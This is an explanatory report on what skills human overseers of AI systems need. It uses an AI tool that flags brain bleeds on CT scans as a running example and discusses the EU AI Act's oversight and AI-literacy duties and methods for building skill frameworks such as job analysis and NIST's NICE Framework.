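# Defining the skills people need to oversee AI systems

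## What overseers do and what is meant by competence

Human oversight of an AI system is deliberate monitoring by people who can intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Overseers are the people an organisation assigns to this work, whatever their job titles. Examples include a radiologist who checks a scan-reading tool, a hiring manager who checks automated interview scores, and an air traffic controller who checks predicted flight paths. Laws and company policies depend on overseers to catch what the system gets wrong, and increasingly call for them to be competent. Professional societies, standards bodies, regulators and employers try to establish what an overseer must know and be able to do through skill frameworks, which are published, organised lists of tasks, knowledge and skills. They then train, test and certify people against those lists.

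### Why people oversee AI systems

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives practical, ethical and legal reasons for human oversight. People can take over when a system breaks down and catch outputs that are wrong or discriminatory. Their involvement keeps somebody accountable for decisions that affect other people's lives. In some places the law also requires it. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarises it in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

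The skills an overseer needs depend on which of these reasons applies. A hospital can make someone answerable for a diagnosis by having them sign it, even if they are not good at finding the software's mistakes. But if the hospital also wants fewer missed diagnoses, the signer must be able to find those mistakes.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when someone uses an AI system for a specific task. One or more people, often across several departments or organisations, monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe. The word "deliberate" excludes users who happen to spot an error, since an organisation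 has to designate and train overseers. "Sufficiently" is less definite because, as the lawyers at the 2025 seminar that led to the definition noted, any threshold for sufficient oversight rests on a value judgment. A standard of competence has to take its threshold from that judgment.

Overseers can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank by difficulty. The easiest is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Finding and overriding the system's errors is harder. The hardest is to override errors while leaving good outputs alone, consistently enough that the person and the system do better together than either would separately.

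### A tool that flags bleeding on head scans

A patient arrives in an emergency department after a fall, and the hospital takes a CT scan of the head, a stack of X-ray cross-sections. Software checks the images for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage). In Gaube and colleagues' version of this example, the tool marks suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding and can move suspicious scans up the reading list. A radiologist reads the images, uses or ignores the marks, and signs the report. A clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance over weeks and months.

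Such tools are accurate but still make many mistakes. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies, reports that commercial systems have a sensitivity of 0.899 (the share of real bleeds that the tool flags) and a specificity of 0.951 (the share of clean scans that it leaves alone). How often an overseer meets each kind of error depends on how many patients have a bleed. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of 682 trauma patients, 98 (14.4%) had one. If the pooled rates held for 1,000 such patients, the radiologist would face about 129 correct alarms, 42 false alarms and 15 bleeds with no alarm. In a hospital where only 50 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, roughly half of the alarms would be false. The meta-analysis also found that sensitivity dropped by 7 to 8%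 between benchmark tests and real use, so the number of missed bleeds could well be higher. In the trauma study, junior radiologists working with the tool did better than either did alone, which is some evidence that a person helps.

### Three layers of oversight

The radiologist and the safety officer oversee the same tool but rarely look at the same thing. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight.

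In real-time oversight, the overseer can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm, as the radiologist does when correcting a report on one patient. Systemic oversight deals with many cases over time. Its remedies include recalibrating or retraining the system and changing the task, the staff's training or the organisation around them. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, and its overseers can demand retraining or withdraw an approval. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but in their own head-scan case, regulators and compliance officers work from periodic audits and incident notices, which is a more believable account.

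Overseers need to look across cases because some failures can't be seen in any single scan. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a relative decline in one tool's performance during night shifts, which nobody could have detected from one patient's images. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a plainer case at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own. The weekly run count of one of them, a brain-imaging tool, fell to zero because someone had changed the text label on a type of scan and the routing software no longer recognised the images it should have passed on. The team noticed because of a weekly email and a control chart. On another occasion, a spike in activity led them to a new user who was clicking on the results of the wrong algorithm, and they rewrote their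 teaching materials.

The layers also depend on each other. A hospital cannot calculate a tool's sensitivity as scans come in, because nobody yet knows which patients were truly bleeding. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, therefore suggests comparing the tool's output with the radiologist's final report. That comparison is impossible without a radiologist, a difficulty that *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises about software that would report X-rays unaided. If radiologists start to defer to the tool (automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it), their reports will agree with it more often, and the safety officer's figures will improve while care gets worse.

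Many hospitals may have no working systemic layer of oversight. According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), radiology tools commonly run unmonitored after deployment, so each user has to work out which outputs to trust.

### Monitoring, assessing, deciding, intervening

Overseers in every layer repeat the same cycle. They monitor the system and its surroundings, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, intervene, and monitor the effects. They may also legitimately decide to do nothing. The table follows the simplified head-scan case of Gaube and colleagues, with some details from their longer version.

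| | Radiologist (real-time) | Clinical safety officer (systemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | The images, the tool's marks and scores, the patient's history and earlier scans | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, shifts after a software or protocol change |
| Assesses | Whether the output is wrong, and what harm to this patient could follow | Whether a pattern is chance or a real decline, and how many patients it affects |
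| Decides | Whether to accept, ignore or override the output | Whether the pattern is serious; a governance committee then decides on limits to the tool's use |
| Can change | The report, the reading order, an urgent referral | Nothing in the tool directly; the clinical lead suspends it and reports to the vendor |

In the right-hand column, the safety officer monitors and assesses, but other people hold the power to act. In the longer version, Gaube and colleagues give the systemic overseers as a group the authority to restrict or suspend the tool. A hospital has to choose between these arrangements, and the choice affects which skills the safety officer needs. An officer without that authority needs to be able to persuade a committee, while one who shares it needs to be able to decide when to switch off a diagnostic tool.

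Monitoring can fail because the relevant information never reaches the overseer, because the overseer does not notice it, or because the overseer notices it but misreads it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a commercial bleeding detector. In seven comments, radiologists complained that the output was late or missing when they dictated the report, a problem that training them would not fix. In many others, they blamed false alarms on calcium deposits and image artefacts, and dismissing such an alarm correctly requires interpreting the scan. Only 2 of the 65 said that they trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression. That might be sound judgment or stubbornness, and the survey cannot show which because it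 did not record who was right.

### Who works in which layer

An operator's main job is to run or use the AI system in a task. Operators become overseers when the organisation also makes them responsible for checking outputs, so the radiologist is both an operator and an overseer. A reviewer, such as a senior radiologist who looks at borderline cases, works in real time if the output is held until they have reviewed it, and in the systemic layer if they sample finished cases to look for patterns. Faas and colleagues note that organisations usually fill such roles with domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or with oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The safety officer works in the systemic layer.

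Auditors are harder to classify because their powers vary. An auditor examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion, mostly for the compliance layer. Some can also intervene. In the air traffic control case that Gaube and colleagues describe, compliance staff, including audit teams, can suspend a system. An auditor who can only report does the monitoring part of oversight and relies on someone else to intervene.

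Supervisors of AI agents, which are systems that take actions to carry out multi-step tasks, fit the scheme least well. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and point to guardrails that designers set before deployment. The closest worked example, from the seminar report of Langer and colleagues, is a person who remotely supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The supervisor does not watch the vehicles continuously. A vehicle that meets a critical situation sends a request, which interrupts whatever the supervisor is doing, while its software makes any decisions that cannot wait. The supervisor can choose a route, call in a response team or order the vehicle into a safe state. The supervisor mostly needs to grasp unfamiliar situations quickly from incomplete information and to rank requests that arrive together, skills that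 have little in common with a radiologist's gradually acquired familiarity with one kind of image.

One person may hold several of these roles. A radiologist who overrides a false alarm and then reports a run of similar ones has acted as operator, real-time overseer and informant for the systemic layer within a few minutes. Gaube and colleagues describe a starker case in automated insulin delivery, where the person with diabetes operates the pump, oversees it and suffers the consequences if it goes wrong. Sharing one role among several people also carries a risk. When the same team documented a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found that each might leave the checking to the other.

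### Knowledge, skill, competence, qualification and authority

People use words like "competence" loosely, and standards writers did too. ISO (2014), the international standards body, issued a separate vocabulary to make terms consistent across its many documents on people's competence.

ISO's definition of knowledge, as reproduced in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, covers facts, principles and understanding that a person has acquired through experience or education. The radiologist knows that calcium and fresh blood both look bright on a CT scan. A skill is the ability to apply such knowledge. The EU's *Descriptors defining levels in the European Qualifications Framework (EQF)* divides skills into cognitive skills, which involve thinking, and practical skills, which involve handling methods, tools and instruments. Telling calcium from blood on a new scan is a cognitive skill.

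A competency is a named set of related knowledge and skills that a job is said to need. Gaube and colleagues name several for the radiologist who oversees the tool: interpreting head scans, understanding the tool's intended use and limits, recognising its failure modes (the ways it goes wrong), and combining its output with the clinical picture under time pressure.

Competence, in the singular, means being able to do the whole job to a required standard under its real conditions. Electropedia's *competence* (2020) defines it more briefly as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", a wording taken from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. ISO (2026) is a newer edition of that standard. The difference between competence and competencies is easy to overlook. A radiologist may show every competency on the list, one at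 a time, on a quiet afternoon, and still miss bleeds at four in the morning with a queue of scans and a ringing phone.

A qualification is the formal result of an assessment. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2016)383* (2017) reproduces a definition under which a person obtains a qualification when a competent authority determines that he or she has achieved learning outcomes to given standards. The Council of the European Union's *European Qualifications Framework for lifelong learning* (2017) describes qualifications as signals to employers of what their holders "in principle" know and can do. INAB, Ireland's accreditation body, states more directly in *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment* that competence "can be independent of qualification".

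Suppose the hospital hires a qualified radiologist who has read chest scans for ten years but has never used a bleeding detector. She does not know that the tool underperforms on scans blurred by movement or taken after surgery, so when it raises no alarm on a blurred scan, she may take that as reassurance. Despite her qualification, she is not yet competent to oversee this tool. Conversely, a technician who has spent years correcting a tool's output may know its weaknesses better than anyone but have no formal qualification.

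Authority is permission to act and the access needed to do so, and people cannot gain it through study. If the safety officer correctly spots that missed bleeds have doubled since the hospital replaced a scanner, but only the governance committee may restrict the tool, her competence lets her find the fault, but she can only write to the committee and wait. Formal authority may not be enough either. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, the radiologist always remained responsible for the final reading, yet 21 of the 65 respondents said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool.

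Any list of skills can cover only part of what makes an overseer effective. Faas and colleagues adopt a four-part test, originally from Sterz and colleagues, under which an effective overseer must have the following: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risk, control over their own conduct (which fatigue, for example, takes away), and the motivation to do the job properly. Training mainly supplies the knowledge. The employer has to provide the means to intervene, and also sets the shifts and incentives that affect fatigue and motivation.

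### From a role to a certificate

Employers can seldom observe an overseer's competence before relying on it, so they rely on a certificate. To create one, somebody first defines a role, such as the radiologist who checks the bleeding detector, and breaks it into tasks, such as deciding whether to override an alarm. Somebody then lists the knowledge and skill each task needs. The guide from INAB calls this step a job or practice analysis, and under the guide, this analysis should also determine the exam content and how often people must recertify. Trainers use the list to build a course, and examiners use it to build a test. Those who pass receive the certificate, which the glossary of the African Continental Qualifications Framework (2021) describes as an official document that records a person's achievements after a standard assessment.

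Each step relies on the one before it, without a check for errors. If the analysis overlooked scans blurred by movement, the course and the test will probably omit them too. The certificate will look the same either way, so a hospital manager who uses it to put its holder on the night shift cannot tell that anything was left out.

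## What the law requires of overseers and auditors

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the general legal standard for overseers. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act, which came into force in August 2024, as the world's first horizontal AI law, meaning that it applies across sectors. Its oversight requirements apply to high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that some systems count as high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit checks, education or policing. Others count because they are products, or safety components of products, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A bleeding detector is a medical device, so it would normally be high-risk under Annex I.

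A hospital cannot avoid this classification by having a radiologist sign every report. In draft guidelines, the European Commission took the view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

Under the Act, the provider (here the software vendor) must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer (here the hospital) must assign people who are able to oversee it.

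### What the provider must make possible

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which governs design, oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It should also address foreseeable misuse. If a vendor designs a bleeding detector for adults and can foresee that emergency departments will use it on children, the oversight measures have to allow for that.

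The provider must identify these measures before selling the system. It can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. How extensive they are depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things. The table's first column summarizes the Act, and the other two apply it to the bleeding detector.

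| Overseers must be able to | What the vendor could supply | What the radiologist still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for different kinds of scan, including scans blurred by movement | The habit of asking which kind of scan this one is |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning in the manual or on the screen | The discipline to read the images independently |
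| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what the probability score means | A sense of how common bleeds are among the hospital's patients |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | A button that dismisses a mark | The ability to tell calcium from blood |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A switch that restores the ordinary reading list | Knowledge of when to stop it, and the hospital's permission |

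Article 14 makes the vendor responsible only for the middle column. The vendor must ensure that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, but only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". On automation bias, the Act requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of the tendency. A radiologist can know that people over-rely on such tools and still miss a bleed that the tool did not flag. A vendor might therefore meet this requirement with a warning that does not change how radiologists read scans.

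The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. An inspector can easily verify that two people confirmed a match, but the Act does not define what makes them competent.

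### What the deployer must supply

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not define competence or specify a degree, licence, course or pass mark, and it does not require anyone to test the overseers. Deployers are also free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

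The word "necessary" makes the standard depend on the job, so the hospital has to work out what the job requires. It can sensibly start with the vendor's instructions, which it must follow anyway. If radiologists are instructed to compare each mark with the patient's earlier scans, they must have access to those scans, time to open them and the skill to compare them. But a hospital that relies only on the instructions will miss whatever they leave out. If the vendor never mentions that the tool does badly on scans taken after surgery, the hospital would not learn of the problem from Article 26(2) itself.

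The article lists competence and training separately, so the hospital probably needs to show both. On that reading, an experienced radiologist with no training on the tool would fall short even if she oversees it well, and so would a colleague who has completed the course but cannot do the work. A recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that overseers' competence should include "an adequate level of AI literacy". According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

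Article 26 also covers the safety officer's work, though it does not name the role. The hospital must monitor the system's operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and suspend use of the tool. It must report a serious incident immediately to the vendor, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

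The safety officer who finds that missed bleeds have doubled has to wait for a committee. The law places the duty to suspend on the hospital as a whole, so the hospital may leave the decision with its committee, but the committee would need to be able to meet quickly. It is less clear whether the safety officer must meet the competence standard. The standard covers people assigned to "human oversight", while the duty to monitor falls on the deployer, and no particular person is assigned to do it. Since Article 14 includes monitoring for anomalies among an overseer's tasks, a cautious hospital would apply the standard to the safety officer too.

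### When these duties apply

None of this binds the hospital yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, which were generally to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, such as the bleeding detector.

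The legislators explained in the recitals that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification. The new dates are fixed. An earlier version would have made the start depend on whether the Commission judged the supporting material ready, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legal 500 therefore advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

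Even after those dates, some overseers will fall outside the rules:

- **Older systems.** If a vendor first sold a model of bleeding detector in the EU before 2 August 2028, the Act's high-risk rules will reach that model only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, the vendor can go on selling new copies of the unchanged model, so a private hospital could install one in 2029 without taking on the Article 26 duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors update medical software often, so a great deal will depend on which updates count as significant.
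- **Products under other safety laws.** By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit certain requirements for Annex I products because another EU law gives equal or better protection. The legislators included Article 14 among the provisions it may limit, but not Article 26. The vendor's design duties could therefore shrink while the hospital's staffing duty stays the same.
- **Machinery.** The amendment moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which most of the Act, including Article 26, does not apply. The Commission must carry the Act's design requirements over into the machinery rules by August 2028, but the list of what it must carry over leaves out Article 26. A factory that uses an AI safety component in a machine will thus have a machine designed for oversight, but no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer.

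### AI literacy before and after the 2026 amendment

Article 4, the Act's other provision on people's knowledge, has applied since February 2025 and concerns AI literacy. The Act defines this broadly as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Article 4 covers every provider and deployer, whatever the system's risk, and includes both employees and others who operate or use AI on an organisation's behalf, such as contractors.

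The original AI literacy obligation, as Cabral (2025) quotes it, required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The European Union also added that organisations do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Both versions require organisations to consider people's existing knowledge and experience, the context of use, and the people on whom they will use the system.

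In recital 8, the legislators explained that organisations had reported that a strict duty to reach a sufficient level of literacy did not suit all types of provider and deployer. Data also indicated that the duty created an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The legislators added that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible penalties. That seems optimistic, because the old duty was meant to change firms that did not treat literacy as a priority, and those that already did would have had little trouble meeting it.

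The change is still smaller than it looks. The phrase "to their best extent" had already softened the old duty, and the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the amendment, stated that the AI Office would not impose strict requirements for a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amendment therefore removed a target that nobody had specified. A&O Shearman calls the remaining duty an "obligation of means", which requires a firm to make an effort but not to achieve a result.

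Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) explains what this means in practice in *AI literacy*. Firms do not need standardised training, an external certificate or an AI officer, and authorities will not check their measures in advance. But firms should work out who uses which systems and for what, and choose measures that plausibly fit those uses. The agency suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the particular system and its risks, and then training people for specific roles. It also advises firms to record what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part, because a lack of literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results. Such records would show that the radiologist attended a session on the bleeding detector, but not whether she can spot its mistakes.

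The Commission must help by publishing practical examples, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives that take European competence frameworks into account. Recital 8 mentions two such frameworks, one on the digital skills of citizens and the other on AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Neither seems likely to be much help to a hospital that has to decide who may override a diagnostic tool.

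### Why Article 26(2) survives the change

The law still expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to reach a particular level of skill, though a hospital manager who reads the new Article 4 might conclude otherwise.

The new sentence in Article 4 begins with "This obligation", so it limits only the duty in Article 4. The amending regulation changes the articles on either side of Article 26, but not Article 26 itself or Article 14. Article 4 requires an organisation to take measures for everyone who works with AI, whereas Article 26(2) applies only to high-risk systems and requires the deployer to assign oversight to people "who have" the necessary competence. A hospital that meets Article 4 by training all its staff diligently still breaches Article 26(2) if it assigns oversight of a high-risk system to someone who lacks that competence.

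Even before the amendment, Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* (2025) described the training, authority and support of overseers of high-risk systems as related to the Article 4 duty on AI literacy but separate from it. The recital that describes AI literacy as part of an overseer's competence also supports this reading. If adequate literacy is part of the competence that Article 26(2) requires, a hospital could not excuse an overseer's ignorance of AI by citing the new Article 4.

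This argument is less persuasive for now because only the weaker of the two duties, the one in Article 4, applies until December 2027, or until August 2028 for the bleeding detector.

### Who may examine the system

The Act sets more detailed requirements for the organisations that examine AI systems than for the people who oversee them. Before a vendor sells certain high-risk systems, an independent organisation designated by an authority, called a conformity assessment body, must check them against the Act's requirements. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that show which systems each body may assess. One set of codes refers to product laws, one to kinds of biometric system, and one to types of technology. A body that assesses bleeding detectors would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for systems that process images and video.

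The European Union's legislators wrote in the recitals that this list of codes should ensure the bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess. The codes help by stopping a body that knows only text-processing systems from applying to examine a system that reads scans. But they describe the scope of an organisation's work and do not specify the education or experience of the person who examines the file. Some codes are also very broad. AI agents, for example, share one code with all other emerging technologies that have no code of their own.

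The Act also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, to appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. The provision does not specify any qualifications for them, so the Office has to judge for itself whom to appoint.

A conformity assessment body checks that the vendor has designed a bleeding detector that people can oversee, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a similar check on whether radiologists at the hospital deploying it can do so.

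### Open standards and named qualifications

Article 26(2) is an open standard, because it states what the deployer must achieve and leaves the details to the deployer. Legislators could instead specify qualifications, for instance by requiring everyone who oversees a bleeding detector to hold a radiology licence and to have passed a course on the tool within the past two years.

The main argument for an open standard is that the law covers very different jobs. The Act applies to recruiters, border guards, bank staff and radiologists, and no one degree or course would suit them all. The Bundesnetzagentur makes this argument about AI literacy, where it sees no "one-size-fits-all solution", and the European Commission adds that AI changes quickly. Requiring named qualifications can also exclude an experienced technician who lacks them and admit a qualified radiologist who is new to the tool.

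The argument for named qualifications is that an inspector can check them before anything goes wrong. A hospital that cannot produce a required licence is in breach. Under an open standard, the hospital decides what competence is necessary and whether its staff have it. A regulator who disagrees has to argue about what the job required, and may not have good evidence until a patient has been harmed. Smaller organisations may find an open standard harder to follow than a list, because they have to work out for themselves what competence they need. Legislators loosened Article 4 to spare small firms a burden, but some of those firms might have preferred specific requirements.

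Named requirements can go out of date, but the risk may be overstated. The Commission can update the codes for conformity assessment bodies to reflect technical progress without a new law, and legislators could make a list of overseer qualifications just as easy to amend. Detailed guidance can also make an open standard easier to check. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on several provisions, including Article 26, and these could describe what competence means for particular uses. Until they do, employers who want something more definite have to turn to private and professional schemes, which have no special standing under Article 26.

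The choice matters less where another law already controls who may do the job. Doctors need a licence whether or not they use AI, and Article 26 leaves such rules in place, so for the radiologist the open standard adds to an already verified qualification. A hiring manager who oversees automated interview scores usually has no licence, so the employer's view of what is "necessary" may be the only standard. The case for naming at least a minimum qualification is therefore stronger in recruitment than in radiology.

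## How a skill framework is built

The usual way for an employer to work out what competence is "necessary" for a job is job analysis, a structured study of what people in the job do and the knowledge and skills they need to do it well. Employers use it for hiring and training, and certification bodies use it to justify what they put in an exam. The resulting list becomes a skill framework when someone organises and publishes it.

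### Job analysis

Suppose the hospital hires an analyst to find out what a radiologist needs in order to oversee the bleeding detector. The analyst first decides which work belongs to the role and which belongs to someone else. Telling the safety officer about a run of similar false alarms is a borderline task. If the analyst assumes that the safety officer will spot such runs, and whoever analyses the safety officer's job assumes that radiologists will report them, neither list of tasks will include it.

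The analyst then lists the tasks within those bounds. Job holders describe their work, the analyst watches some of them do it, and together they review the vendor's manual, the hospital's procedures and any incident reports. The radiologist's list might include comparing the tool's marks with the images, dismissing a false alarm, reporting a bleed that the tool missed, and returning to the ordinary reading order when the tool fails.

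Job holders rate each task for importance and frequency, often on a scale from 1 to 5. How the analyst combines the ratings matters a lot for oversight, because multiplying them can remove rare but important tasks. Comparing marks with images might get a 4 for importance and a 5 for frequency, for a score of 20, while stopping the tool in an emergency might get a 5 and a 1, for a score of 5. If the analyst drops every task that scores below 8, the list loses stopping the tool, which the AI Act says overseers must be able to do. It is safer to keep every task with a high importance rating, however rare it is.

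Frequency ratings are also limited because they can reflect only the events that raters notice. At the error rates given earlier for trauma patients, about 15 scans in 1,000 show a bleed that the tool did not flag. A radiologist who reads 20 such scans in a shift would read one with an unflagged bleed every three or four shifts, but her rating would leave out any she did not notice.

For each remaining task, the analyst works out what a person must know and be able to do to complete it. Working backwards from how the task goes wrong helps. For example, if radiologists accept false alarms because they do not know that calcium can look like fresh blood, the analyst adds a knowledge statement to the list, but if they know this and still cannot tell the two apart, the analyst adds a skill statement.

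Experts who did not help write the list then validate it by removing statements that are irrelevant to the job and adding any that are missing. Missing statements are much harder to spot, because the experts have to think of them themselves. To help, the analyst can give them a set of past incidents and ask which knowledge or skill on the list would have prevented each one. If they cannot match an incident to any statement, the list probably has a gap.

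The last step is to set the required level. "Skill in finding unflagged bleeds" could describe a radiologist who finds half of them or one who finds nearly all. A common approach is to ask experts to estimate how a person barely good enough for the job would perform. The experts can say what is achievable, but the hospital has to decide how many missed bleeds it will tolerate.

### Cognitive task analysis

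Job analysis relies on people describing their work, but experts often cannot describe the most skilled part of it. If asked how she checks the AI tool, an experienced radiologist may say that she looks at the images herself. That is true, but it gives a trainee nothing to practise. After thousands of scans, she notices things quickly and no longer puts them into words.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering such judgments. In a common version, an interviewer asks the expert about one hard case rather than about the job in general. The expert first tells the story without interruption. The two then go back over it and build a timeline, marking each point where she noticed something, changed her mind or could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what she saw, what she had expected, what else she considered and what a trainee would probably have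 missed. The interviewer may also change a detail, such as the patient's age, and ask whether she would have made the same decision.

Suppose the radiologist describes a case in which the tool did not flag a thin bleed along the inside of a patient's skull. At first, she says only that she saw the bleed and reported it. When the analyst questions her, she adds that she had nearly signed the report as normal. She looked again because the patient was taking blood thinners and the scan was slightly blurred, and the lack of an alert does not reassure her when a scan is blurred. She then changed the display contrast, because a thin layer of blood next to bone is hard to see at the usual setting. The analyst can now add three things to the list that the radiologist had not mentioned when describing her job: a reason to look again, a weakness of the tool and a technique for finding the bleed.

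These interviews take hours, so analysts tend to do only a few. People also revise their memories once they know how a case ended, and an expert may credit a cue that made no difference. Analysts can reduce these problems by interviewing several experts separately about the same scan, checking their accounts against the computer's log, and testing whether trainees who learn the cue find more bleeds.

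A harder problem for oversight is that experts can only describe errors they know about. A radiologist who missed a bleed may never learn of it if the patient went to another hospital. An analyst who relies on cases that experts volunteer will therefore collect mostly successes. It would be better to start from missed bleeds that were found later, for example on a follow-up scan, and ask the radiologist who read the first scan what she remembers. This requires some tact and a hospital that will not punish her for answering.

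### The grammar of a statement

Once analysts know what a job requires, they have to write it down in a form that trainers and examiners can use. The most detailed public rules for this come from the NICE Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for cybersecurity jobs. *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* (Petersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of statement and offers the approach as a guide for other fields.

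| Statement | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An activity directed at the organisation's objectives | "Troubleshoot system hardware and software" |
| Knowledge | A set of concepts that a person can retrieve from memory | "Knowledge of cyberspace threats and vulnerabilities" |
| Skill | The capacity to perform an observable action | "Skill in recognizing the alerts of an Intrusion Detection System" |

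A task statement describes the work and begins with the activity, while knowledge and skill statements describe the person doing it. A task may require many kinds of knowledge and skill, and the same knowledge may apply to many tasks. Skills must be observable, which rules out statements such as "appreciates the limits of AI", because an examiner cannot observe appreciation.

A task statement also leaves out the purpose of the task, because organisations may do the same thing for different reasons. This makes the statement easier to reuse but less useful for oversight, where the required skill level depends largely on the purpose. "Review the tool's output" could mean signing it off so that someone is accountable, or searching thoroughly for bleeds the tool missed. An employer has to add the purpose before using a borrowed statement to train or test anyone.

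NIST applies these rules continually. In *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), it removed "Skill in allocating resources" as too broad and expanded "Skill in creating policies" to specify policies that reflect legal, regulatory and organisational requirements. Rewording skill statements does not add missing skills, though. When NIST (2022) redrafted its statements to follow an authoring guide, it said it was not filling gaps at that stage.

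### Work roles and competency areas

NIST groups the statements into work roles and competency areas. A work role is a grouping of work for which someone is responsible or accountable, so it includes tasks. According to the NIST (2025) meeting minutes, updated roles in recent versions also show which knowledge and skills each task needs. A competency area has no tasks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines it as a cluster of related knowledge and skill statements that correlate with a person's capability to perform tasks in a particular domain.

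In the hospital, "overseer of the bleeding detector" would be a work role and "medical AI" a competency area. A physicist who teaches a course on medical AI may have everything in the competency area without being responsible for any scans. The radiologist who signs the reports has the work role even if she hasn't learned what the competency area covers.

The distinction used to be looser, and an example from Petersen and colleagues shows why it matters. In it, two data analysis competencies have identical descriptions. An employer assesses one by giving candidates a computer and a data set and watching them do the analysis. A certification body assesses the other with a test of knowledge and skill statements, which candidates may take on paper. Both groups of candidates can claim competency in data analysis, but only the employer has seen its candidates analyse any data. An analyst who reuses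 a named competency should therefore find out what its holders had to do to earn it.

### What NIST's AI Security area covers

NIST's competency area for AI Security, which might seem an obvious starting point for overseers, was developed by NIST (2024) with support from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* explains that the draft drew on existing material, including NIST's own framework for managing AI risk, the US defence department's list of cyber jobs and a university curriculum project. In *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment* (2025), NIST then invited practitioners and educators to comment. It also proposed changes there to the work role of cybercrime investigator, which it had reviewed with experts from the FBI and the Department of Justice. NIST could consult experts on that role because investigators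 have done the job for years.

NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) describes the finished area as the capability to understand AI systems and use them securely, maximising their benefits and minimising their risks. An earlier description, which CISA reproduces, was mostly about protecting AI from cyberattacks, containing it and countering its malicious use. The newer description also fits employees who only use AI, and it brings the area closer to oversight.

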